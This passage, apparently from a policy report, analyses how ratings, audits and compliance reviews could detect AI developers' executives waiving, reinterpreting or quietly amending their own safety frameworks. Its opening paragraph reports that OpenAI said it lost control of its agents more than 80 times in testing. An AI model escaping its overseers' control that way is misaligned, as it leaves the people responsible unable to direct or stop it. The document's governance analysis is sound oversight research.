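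The complaint also shows how hard it is to get facts without management's help. A subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, is the strongest tool in this section because a court can order a company that refuses one to comply. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI responded with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The company told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly would not give details of every incident. The state can now ask a judge to enforce its demands, but that takes time, and the models stay in use meanwhile.

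### Europe, other states and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its *Code of Practice* (2025) offers a way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still binds it. Signatories must define in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if it is. The company makes this judgement itself but must give its reasons in writing to the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission.

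The Code also comes closest to making internal audit a legal expectation. Under it, signatories should assign oversight of severe risks to a body such as a board committee, and have someone, for example a head of internal audit, assure that body that the processes work. The wording lets each company decide what is appropriate.

| Rule | Waiver | Reinterpretation | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breach, if the rule is in the legal framework | Open to challenge, with a good-faith defence for statements | Allowed; company must publish material changes and its reasons |
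| EU Code and AI Act | Breach of the commitment to carry out the framework | The AI Office can demand the reasoning and disagree | Allowed; company must explain the change and send the AI Office the new text within five business days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and test models itself, so it does not have to rely entirely on what a company volunteers.

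New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's model, but the law is stricter in places. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator will publish yearly assessments of the developers, so someone outside the companies will have a continuing duty to examine them.

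Illinois' SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028. An auditor could compare a company's conduct with its framework and find an undisclosed waiver. Whether she could challenge the company's interpretation of the framework will depend on how far her task extends beyond checking procedure. She is unlikely to object to an amendment that followed the proper steps.

Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection might encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also tempt them to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, an early step towards the kind of supervision the PCAOB provides for accountants.

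The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. According to press accounts, it also includes internal controls and a board committee, so on paper it covers much of what COSO would ask for. It is voluntary, and a company that waived, reinterpreted or abandoned it would break no law. It has had some effect, though. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the company's programme as support for its commitments under the accord but, as Mowshowitz noticed, does not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

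## How do existing ratings score leadership discretion?

People outside an AI developer seldom see how its leaders make decisions, but anyone can grade the documents it publishes, and several groups do. None set out to measure management override, though each gives some credit for controls that restrain leaders.

### A rubric without published grades

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* sorts seven criteria into three categories. Under effectiveness, graders judge whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it (credibility and robustness). Under adherence, they judge whether the company will follow it (feasibility, compliance and empowerment). Under assurance, they judge whether outsiders can check effectiveness and adherence (transparency and external scrutiny). Twenty-one indicators specify the criteria, and graders give each criterion a grade from A,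 the "gold standard", to F.

Override falls mainly under adherence. The compliance indicators cover who is responsible for implementing the framework, whether they have an incentive to comply, whether the company monitors them, and whether someone oversees them, ideally someone who does not implement the framework. An autonomy indicator under empowerment covers whether they are safe from interference by colleagues with competing interests, such as the product team. Graders also consider whether third parties audit what the company does, under external scrutiny. The clarity indicator could also lower the grade of a text that two people can read differently, as happened with OpenAI's table of safeguards.

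Most of these indicators concern the staff who carry out the rules. None covers whether the chief executive may waive a rule or who decides what it means. A company earns credit on the revisions indicator for updating its framework, regardless of who approves the change or whether it weakens a promise. Graders could raise these points under oversight or autonomy, but some might not.

The rubric's results would also depend on who applies it. Outside experts would work mostly from published text, both in a survey and in a Delphi study, where they grade, discuss their reasons and may then change their grades. An auditor with confidential documents and access to staff could find an unrecorded waiver if the company cooperated.

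Nobody appears to have used the rubric to publish grades for a real company. The paper grades only five invented frameworks, as an illustration, and Stelling and colleagues list the rubric among proposals that were published without being applied.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' AI safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion gets a score between 0% and 100%, and firm commitments ("will") score higher than tentative ones ("may"). One researcher drafted the governance scores, another drafted the rest, and two more checked them all. The team published its weights, along with quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers who disagree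 can recalculate the results.

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance is 20%, but a company that copied the best provision on each governance criterion would score 75%. The researchers suggest that companies may need to adopt existing practices rather than invent new ones, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. They also suggest that some of the best provisions may exist because companies with weaker models find it easy to promise a lot when few people press them to deliver.

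These are the scores on the criteria closest to leadership discretion:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear procedure for go-ahead decisions | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Halting if safeguards fall short | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
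| Committee that advises management | 10% | 90% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Board committee for risk | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Eight of the twelve companies score 0% for having a risk officer, and seven score 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scores highest on internal audit because its framework falls under the company's general audit procedures, although the researchers could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only paperwork. All twelve companies score 0% for promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

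The scores measure discretion well when it comes from loose wording. For example, the researchers marked xAI down for hedging when it wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The scores measure discretion less well when a framework openly gives leaders the decision. A framework scores well on the criterion for go-ahead decisions if it clearly explains who decides and on what basis, regardless of who that is. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore score 75% on it, even though their frameworks leave the final decision to executives.

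The criterion for risk officers calls for an executive who makes sure that risk management works but does not own the risks. Anthropic gets 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, even though the researchers could not tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them. They acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is well designed.

The researchers caution that documents may not reflect practice, so the scores may be too low for a careful company that writes little down or too high for a careless one that writes a great deal. xAI scores 75% for reporting its risks publicly, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The study can therefore detect permitted discretion and, when the researchers score a new version of a company's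 framework, an amendment, but not a waiver or a concealed bypass, because neither changes the text.

The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall and second in governance.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks beyond the frameworks to what companies have done. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, added answers from the five that returned a survey, and sorted the material under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

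Two domains, safety frameworks and governance, bear most directly on leaders' discretion. The safety frameworks domain takes its four indicators, including risk governance, from SaferAI, but leaves the scoring to the experts. The governance domain covers the company's legal structure, how public and how good its whistleblowing policy is, and whether staff can speak up safely in practice. No indicator directly measures whether a company has followed its own framework. The closest are the safety testing indicators, which count only tests that companies carried out, not ones they promised, and an indicator on the pledges that companies made at the Seoul summit.

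The table covers the five companies with a published framework and compares their July 2026 grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 | Frameworks, 2025 | Frameworks, 2026 | Governance, 2025 | Governance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B |
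| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- | C- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D | D | F |

The experts' written remarks deal with discretion more directly than the grades do. The first recommendation for OpenAI is to remove leaders' ability to overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. Reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over release decisions, and that xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to decide, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

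The index's whistleblowing scores can reflect a difference between a company's policy and its conduct. Reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade a former employee to criticise it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but both still scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works.

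Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though the company had dropped its commitment to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others gave credit for the new policy's detail and outside reviews, and the panel had gained a member, so the higher grade does not necessarily mean that the experts approved of dropping the commitment. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the critic gave Anthropic a low grade that the others outweighed or a good grade despite the criticism.

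The institute concedes that it depends on what companies disclose and cannot verify their claims. Its evidence predates the attack on Hugging Face and the release of Astra. The panel is independent of the companies, but one member, Sneha Revanur, has ties to the wider debate about them. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group she founded, disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

### Records of changed commitments

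Ratings show that a framework has been amended only if someone compares two versions using the same method. Stelling and colleagues could do this for xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks during the study.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Commits to outside testing of safeguards | "May" give outside testers or agencies fuller versions of its publications |
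| xAI | Will notify law enforcement immediately | "May" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that review decisions | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | AI research threshold refers to a rate such as twice that of 2020–2024 | Threshold refers to "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | No provision on competitors | May weigh how little risk it adds compared with competitors |

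Every change in the table gives leaders more discretion, and each lowered at least one score. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had found the old wording impractical or wanted to escape it, because neither company explained the changes clearly. They contrast this with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, for which Anthropic published long explanations. Their scores for Anthropic are still based on the version before that rewrite.

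They also report a more suspicious sequence of events at xAI, drawing on the tracker AI Lab Watch. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack ability, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. The order of events does not prove a motive, but someone who read only the final text would see nothing odd. AI Lab Watch could be a useful record of such cases, but according to the Future of Life Institute it was last updated in September 2025, so it covers none of the disputes of 2026.

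Critics who give no scores have sometimes noticed things that ratings would miss. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviews five frameworks, the most recent from March 2025. The three believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence, so leniency was unlikely. But they noticed that Anthropic had removed a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. The commitment to pause itself remained until the following February. A company that stops preparing for a pause makes one more expensive, which gives its leaders a stronger reason to avoid it later.

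As far as the public record shows, the disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic came to light through colleagues, a lawsuit, and line-by-line comparisons of documents, not through any rating.

### What a weighted mean hides

Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 90% for the Safety Advisory Group. On the separate criterion about challenging management they give it 50%, noting that the framework lets leaders decide without the group. For internal audit it gets 0%. These scores then go into OpenAI's governance score as follows, with rounded figures:

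| Part of governance | Weight | OpenAI's score | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 28% | 7.0 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 48% | 9.6 |
| Audit, internal and external | 20% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Oversight by the board and other bodies | 20% | 45% | 9.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Transparency | 5% | 53% | 2.7 |
| Total | 100% | | 35.3 |

The advisory group's score of 90% adds 3 points to the total. The group's value as a restraint depends on whether leaders have to listen to it, but the average counts the two separately. The index's reviewers put deleting the sentence that lets OpenAI's leaders act without the group first on their list of changes for the company. If OpenAI did this and earned full marks for challenge as a result, its governance score would rise by less than 2 points, and its overall score of 33% by less than half a point.

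Promises to halt carry slightly more weight, with the criterion on halting making up 3.25% of the overall score. The commitment to halt caused the most public argument, but if Anthropic's 50% on that criterion had fallen to zero and nothing else had changed, its overall score would have dropped by less than 2 points, from 34% to about 33%. In practice, a rewrite also affects other criteria, some of them for the better.

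The average can also hide a strong control. At least on paper, the South Korean internet company Naver gives final decisions on risk to its board or the board's risk committee instead of its executives. This earns it 90% for board oversight, but its overall score is 10%, the second lowest of the twelve, because its framework contains little on most other subjects.

An accountant would treat these gaps differently, because one material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion unless another control covers the same gap. For OpenAI, the board's safety committee might be that control, if it learns enough before a release. The committee raises the average and the missing audit function lowers it, but the average doesn't reflect whether the committee makes up for the missing function.

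The rubric by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung anticipates this difficulty. They advise against a single overall grade, and suggest that anyone who wants one might multiply the three categories instead of adding them. Suppose one framework scores 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.9 for assurance and 0.1 for adherence, while another scores 0.6 for all three. The first has the higher mean, 0.63 against 0.60. Multiplied, the first gets 0.08 and the second 0.22. Multiplication fits the subject better, because a fine framework that nobody follows protects no one. (The formula they sketch also multiplies each category by a weight, which would not alter the ranking. Raising each category to a power would.)

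### The case for averaging

A stricter rule that set each company's rating to its lowest score on any criterion would give all twelve companies 0%, because none promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Such a rating would not distinguish Anthropic from Cohere. It would also give companies little reason to improve, because a company could fix its scores on 64 of the 65 criteria without raising its rating.

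An average also reduces the effect of a grading mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the line between a 25% and a 50% is not always sharp. Misjudging one of the 65 criteria barely changes the total, whereas under a lowest-score rule one overly harsh score could decide the result. Averages are also easier to follow over time, and Stelling and colleagues kept their method fixed partly so that readers could see whether a company was getting better or worse.

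The appendix lists all the scores and weights behind the average, and the calculations above use nothing else. The index is less transparent because its experts choose their own weights and do not publish them. But an expert who thinks that one clause ruins a framework can give it a low grade for that reason alone, which a fixed formula does not allow.

Accountants can also apply a strict rule because they agree that controls must prevent material misstatements. AI developers have no equivalent agreement, and all twelve companies score below 25% for defining how much risk they will tolerate. A grader who applied a strict rule to them would therefore have to supply and defend a standard for which missing controls are disqualifying.

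## How could a grader test for override?

A grader cannot tell from a framework's text whether a developer's leaders follow it. Researchers have published two detailed proposals for outside checks, one for reviews of compliance with a safety framework and one for audits of the whole company. Both set out the access, evidence and independence that a check on leaders would need, though neither is mainly about override.

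### Proposals for outside checks

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent outsider assess whether a company follows its own framework. They separate this from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework would keep risk acceptable, since a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. A compliance reviewer could draw on four kinds of evidence:

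| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it could reveal about override |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, managers' signed statements | Who is supposed to decide |
| Procedural | Approval e-mails, request tickets, internal reports | Whether the required steps left a record |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, attendance at meetings | How people took the decision in practice |
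| Technical | System logs, test results, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the safeguards worked as claimed |

The least demanding version of the review uses only structural evidence, applies the framework as written and does not require a company that fails to delay anything. A chief executive who had overridden the framework would probably pass, because managers produce nearly all of the structural evidence.

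The most thorough version uses all four kinds and turns each commitment into checks with a yes-or-no answer. For example, a promise to keep a model's safety case accurate after release might become checks for two named monitors, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.) The reviewer then tests a random sample of the checks. This makes vague promises testable, but the company, or a firm it hires, writes the checks and could leave out the ones that would constrain its leaders.

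Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm as possible reviewers and rated none highly on both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews. They suggest pairing a Big Four accounting firm with specialists in testing AI models. Law firms are skilled at interviewing staff, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential. That confidentiality is a drawback in a test of override, because the executives under review may be the people who decide whether anyone else sees the findings.

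*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What she would miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, limited internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
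| AAL-2 | Months; decision records, incident history, interviews across teams | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, cherry-picked test results | Long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; any system, process or decision | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

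Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-2, the highest level they recommend for now, assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and override violates that assumption. An AAL-2 audit might still catch a clumsy override. WorldCom's false entries had no supporting documents and many staff knew about them, so an auditor who read the records and interviewed people across departments would have had a fair chance of finding them.

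Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15%, which may be too strict where there are so few clients. They consider a company's internal auditors too dependent on it to reassure outsiders. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should treat the refusal as evidence against it. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could carry out such audits and gain from demand for them. This is a reason for caution about their general case for auditing, but less so about the limits they describe for each level of audit, which make audits look weaker.

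### A procedure adapted from the audit standards

The six steps below are this report's own adaptation of the auditing standards on override to AI safety frameworks. No standard-setter has adopted them, and nobody has tried them on a developer.

#### Presume the risk and list the points of departure

Like an auditor, the grader presumes the risk of override at every developer, whatever its reputation. Two other IAASB rules apply to the grader unchanged. Audit teams must discuss how managers might override controls at the particular client, and they must not design tests that favour evidence confirming managers' claims.

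Next she lists the points where leaders can depart from the framework, and the evidence that would show whether they did.

| Decision | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Did anyone involved disagree? | Earlier drafts, written objections |
| What does the rule mean? | When did the company adopt this reading? | Dated memos, earlier cases |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | Did the company set the pass mark before the test? | Test plans, all results including discarded ones |
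| How much risk do rivals already create? | Who compared the models, and who checked the comparison? | The analysis and its date |
| Which models does the rule cover? | Did staff use any model before its checks were complete? | Access logs, records of computing use |
| Should the text change? | Which release was pending? | Drafts and board papers |

For every unclear rule, the grader writes down her own reading before she sees any results and invites the company to object. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions and success criteria in advance, as scientists do, to prevent people from choosing a standard that fits the result. If a grader had done this at OpenAI in 2025, the company would have had to say, before it had GPT-5.3-Codex to release, whether its misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. The company might have given the same reading, but the date of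 that reading would have been certain.

#### Ask for a register of exceptions and interpretations

The register should list each waiver and each interpretation of an unclear rule, with the date, the reason, who approved it, which test results the approver had seen, and who was told. If a company has no register, the grader records this as a weakness in the framework's design and has to reconstruct the list from e-mails and meeting minutes.

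A register can look complete and still omit the entry that matters, so the grader checks it against a list of decisions from another source, as an auditor does with a list of journal entries. Records of computing use can show a training run that nobody mentioned, and access logs can show that staff were using a model before its tests finished.

She also asks the chief executive and the other decision-makers to sign a statement that they have disclosed every departure they know of. Auditors collect similar statements about fraud. A dishonest executive will sign too, but he can't later claim that nobody asked him, and a subordinate who drafts the statement may hesitate.

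#### Look back at past risk judgements

The grader then compares the company's earlier judgements about risk with later evidence. A company may have predicted that attackers would need weeks to get round a safeguard, that a model could not work unsupervised for a day, or that no rival would soon have a similar model. Later tests, incidents and rivals' releases often show within months whether such predictions were right, sooner than most accounting estimates for lawsuits or warranty claims can be checked.

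The grader looks for errors in one direction. Suppose ten predictions proved wrong, and nine of them had made release look safer than it was. If honest errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, nine or more would fall on that side about 1% of the time. As with accounting estimates, the errors might share an honest cause, such as underestimating how fast AI is improving. Predictions that outsiders made at the same time help to distinguish an honest mistake from override. If independent evaluators were equally wrong, the company was probably surprised. If they were right and had told the company so, the grader has a reason to ask why its leaders disagreed.

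#### Examine unusual releases and late amendments

Some decisions deserve attention because of how or when the company made them. These include a release that skipped a usual review, a model that went to one large customer early, a safeguard test that staff repeated with different settings after a poor result, a decision that overruled the company's own advisers, and an amendment shortly before a launch. For each amendment, the grader asks how the pending model would have fared under the old text. Anthropic has not published such an assessment for the security clause it narrowed eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

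The list has to include more than the flagship product. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers keep many versions of a model at once, including internal research models and variants for particular customers, and that an auditor who examines only the most visible one may approve a company whose main risk is elsewhere.

Random sampling is a poor way to choose which of these decisions to examine. Suppose a developer took 40 release decisions in a year and its leaders overrode the framework in three of them. A grader who examines ten at random has about a 41% chance of missing all three (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38). To bring that chance below 5%, she would have to examine 25 of the 40.

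Now suppose 12 of the 40 decisions show at least one of the warning signs above. The table gives her chance of missing all three overrides for three ways of choosing ten decisions.

| Overrides that show a warning sign | Ten at random from all 40 | Ten at random from the 12 with signs | Seven from the 12, three from the other 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 41% | 0% | 5% |
| Two | 41% | 2% | 14% |
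| One | 41% | 17% | 33% |
| None | 41% | 100% | 70% |

Selection by risk does much better if the signs are good, but fails completely if leaders know the signs and avoid them. The mixed method gives up some accuracy to guard against this, as auditors do when they make part of their work unpredictable. With only 40 decisions, the grader can also quickly check that each one has the required tests and approvals, and examine ten in detail. The quick check would not detect a false approval.

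#### Interview staff without managers present

People one or two levels below the top are the most likely to witness an override, but Homewood and colleagues expect some staff to censor themselves. Staff may fear retaliation or breaching their confidentiality agreements, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or own shares whose value depends on the next release. CNBC reported that Mikita Balesni, a dismissed OpenAI employee, wrote that former colleagues feared a search of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account.

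The grader can reduce the danger to any one person by choosing the interviewees herself and speaking to enough of them that an interview does not mark someone as a complainant. She might ask every member of the safety testing team and a random selection of engineers the same few questions, such as whether anybody had ever asked them to change, repeat or leave out a test result. Homewood and colleagues also recommend anonymous surveys, and recommend that companies tell staff exactly what their confidentiality agreements allow. If two people's accounts conflict, the grader has to find out why, as the IAASB requires of auditors.

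#### Cap the grade if leaders concealed a bypass

In the last step, the grader caps the company's overall grade at a fixed level, however good its other marks, if it finds that a senior leader set aside a rule that applied and made it look as though the company had followed it. The grader does not have to prove a motive. The cap would still apply to a leader who sincerely thought the model was safe but had staff report a false test result.

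Because the penalty is severe, the grader needs documents or at least two independent witnesses. The company should see the finding and have a chance to answer it before publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar right of reply, with the company's objections on record. The cap should expire once the company has corrected the weakness and passed a further review. Otherwise, its leaders would have no reason to correct it.

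### A weighted mean and a cap compared

Suppose a grader applies the seven criteria of *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* to an invented developer. The rubric assigns no weights, so this example uses invented ones. An A counts as 5 points, a B as 4, and so on down to 0 for an F, and the grader rounds the total to the nearest grade. She then learns that the chief executive told staff to drop the hardest attacks from a safeguard test and report a 99% success rate, so she lowers the compliance grade from B to F.

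| Criterion | Weight | Grade before | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 20% | B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 20% | B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Feasibility | 10% | A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Compliance | 15% | B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Empowerment | 10% | B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Transparency | 15% | A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| External scrutiny | 10% | B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.25 (B) | 3.65 (B) |

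Under the weighted mean, the developer's grade stays at B after the discovery, but a cap would lower it to D.

The result depends partly on the weights. If the grader moved five percentage points from robustness to compliance, the second total would be 3.45, which rounds to a C. She should also reconsider the other marks. The IAASB requires an auditor who finds a deliberately false figure to reconsider how far she can rely on managers' statements and on evidence already gathered. The A for transparency assumed honest reports, and the B for credibility relied on the 99% figure. If the grader lowers transparency to a D and credibility to a C, the total falls to 3.00, a C.

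Re-marking therefore removes some of the difference, and a careful grader might not need a cap. The cap is useful when she cannot tell which other evidence the same people influenced. When one of a chief executive's statements is false, an outsider cannot work out how many others are. If the grader takes a mean, she treats every mark she has not yet disproved as sound.

Choosing a D is a judgment that the audit standards don't imply. Auditors would be stricter, since one material weakness produces an adverse opinion. An F would follow that precedent more closely, but it would give a developer with one concealed bypass the same grade as a developer with no safeguards at all. Some ratings outside accounting already do not average scores. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), in rating a government's handling of AI incidents, reserves the top tier for arrangements that meet four named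 conditions and at least one of two others, so extra strength on one condition cannot make up for another that is missing.

### What outsiders can grade without access

Most graders will have only public documents. These are enough to judge how much discretion a framework gives its leaders, and they are better evidence about amendments than they may seem.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For 64% of the material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not mention that type of commitment at all. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies fully identified 30% of these, compared with 48% of the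 changes that strengthened a commitment.

An AI model did the first round of coding, and Zhu checked about a third of the rows individually. No other person coded the rows independently. Repeated runs of the model largely agreed, which is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy. Zhu also counted commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened, which raises the three-quarters figure. This problem has less effect on the comparison between weakened and strengthened commitments, which held in seven of the eight revisions where he could make it.

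An undisclosed change differs from a concealed bypass because anyone can read the new text. Zhu considers two explanations for the omissions, both from the study of organisations. The people who write the summary may know only about the changes they worked on, which would leave out favourable and unfavourable changes alike. Or an organisation may present itself differently from how it acts, in which case unfavourable changes would be harder to see. His results fit the second explanation better, although a company that likes to advertise improvements would produce the same pattern without meaning to mislead.

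A grader should compare the full texts and keep her own copies, because Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with different text at the same web address or under the same version label. She can also give credit for good disclosure. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since Version 2.2. For one of these revisions, which Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries fully identified only three. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

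Public documents are much weaker evidence about the other ways in which leaders can depart from a rule.

| Departure | With public documents | With inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted discretion | Who decides, by what standard, and who can refuse | Whether the decision-maker went against advice |
| Amendment | What changed and whether the company said so | Whether a pending model would have failed the old text |
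| Reinterpretation | Only what the company publishes about its reading | When the company adopted the reading, and whether it has applied it consistently |
| Waiver | Only if the company discloses it | Register of exceptions, checked against releases |
| Concealed bypass | Almost nothing, unless somebody leaks it | Test logs, messages and private interviews |

An outsider should therefore publish a grade for the framework's design and mark its operation "not tested". If she estimates adherence from the text, a company with well-written rules will get credit for following them. The cap would usually apply in an outsider's rating only after a court case, a leak or a company's own admission.

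A grader who has access to a company may still be unable to publish what she finds. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer approved which private information METR could publish. This arrangement is reasonable for trade secrets, but for a finding about a company's leaders, the grader would need the right to publish her conclusion even if she had to withhold the evidence.

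### Objections to grading discretion

Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria detailed enough to use. This matters less for override than for most subjects, because the grader tests a company against its own rules. But a company with few firm rules has little to break, so it would look better than one that made ambitious promises and once broke one. The grader should therefore always publish the adherence result with the grade for design. The grader can also publish how many commitments were too vague to test. If 20 out of 50 were, readers would know that a clean result covers only the other 30.

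Waivers can also be the right decision. Suppose a developer finds that its current model gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of question, and has a corrected version that has not finished all the required tests. Releasing the corrected version early may be safer than waiting. Under the procedure, the grader does not question this judgement if the company recorded the waiver before the release and somebody without a stake in the release agreed to it. An adequacy review, which needs different experts, would assess whether the decision was wise.

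Lowering a company's grade for recorded waivers could encourage concealment, though some critics would want to do it because each waiver is a rule that the company did not follow. Suppose a recorded waiver lowers the rating by one grade and a concealed waiver lowers it by three if found, but graders find only one concealed waiver in five. Concealment then lowers the rating by 0.6 of a grade on average, so an executive who cares only about the rating will hide the waiver. Recording is better for the rating only if its penalty is smaller than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of discovery. Since nobody knows that chance, the safest penalty for a recorded waiver is none.

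The remaining case is a company that waives everything and keeps perfect records. If it has set aside the same safeguard in nine of its last twelve releases, the safeguard restrains it very little, and the grader can lower the mark for the framework's design. Penalizing frequent waivers restores some of the incentive to hide them, but an occasional disclosed waiver still does not lower the rating. The grader has no control over other penalties. Under California's SB 53, even a disclosed waiver can be a breach of the law, so some executives will have a reason to hide one however the grader treats waivers.

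Another objection is that developers make too few major decisions to grade. If leaders override one decision in ten, a sample of five will contain no override about 59% of the time, so a clean record of five is weak evidence of good conduct. The grader can add smaller decisions, such as delayed tests and security exceptions, and combine several years, although a company's leaders and rules may change in that time. She should also report that she found no override in five decisions, not that the company complies. A small sample matters less for the cap, because a single documented bypass is strong evidence even if she has examined only five decisions.

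Graders may depend on the companies they grade, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers want to keep large clients, and that this pressure may be strongest at small firms, where one client can provide much of the income. Specialist evaluators are far smaller than the developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would pay their own costs. Even without a fee, evaluators would depend on the company for access. It could decline to renew that access, and a cap on its grade would give it a strong reason to do so.

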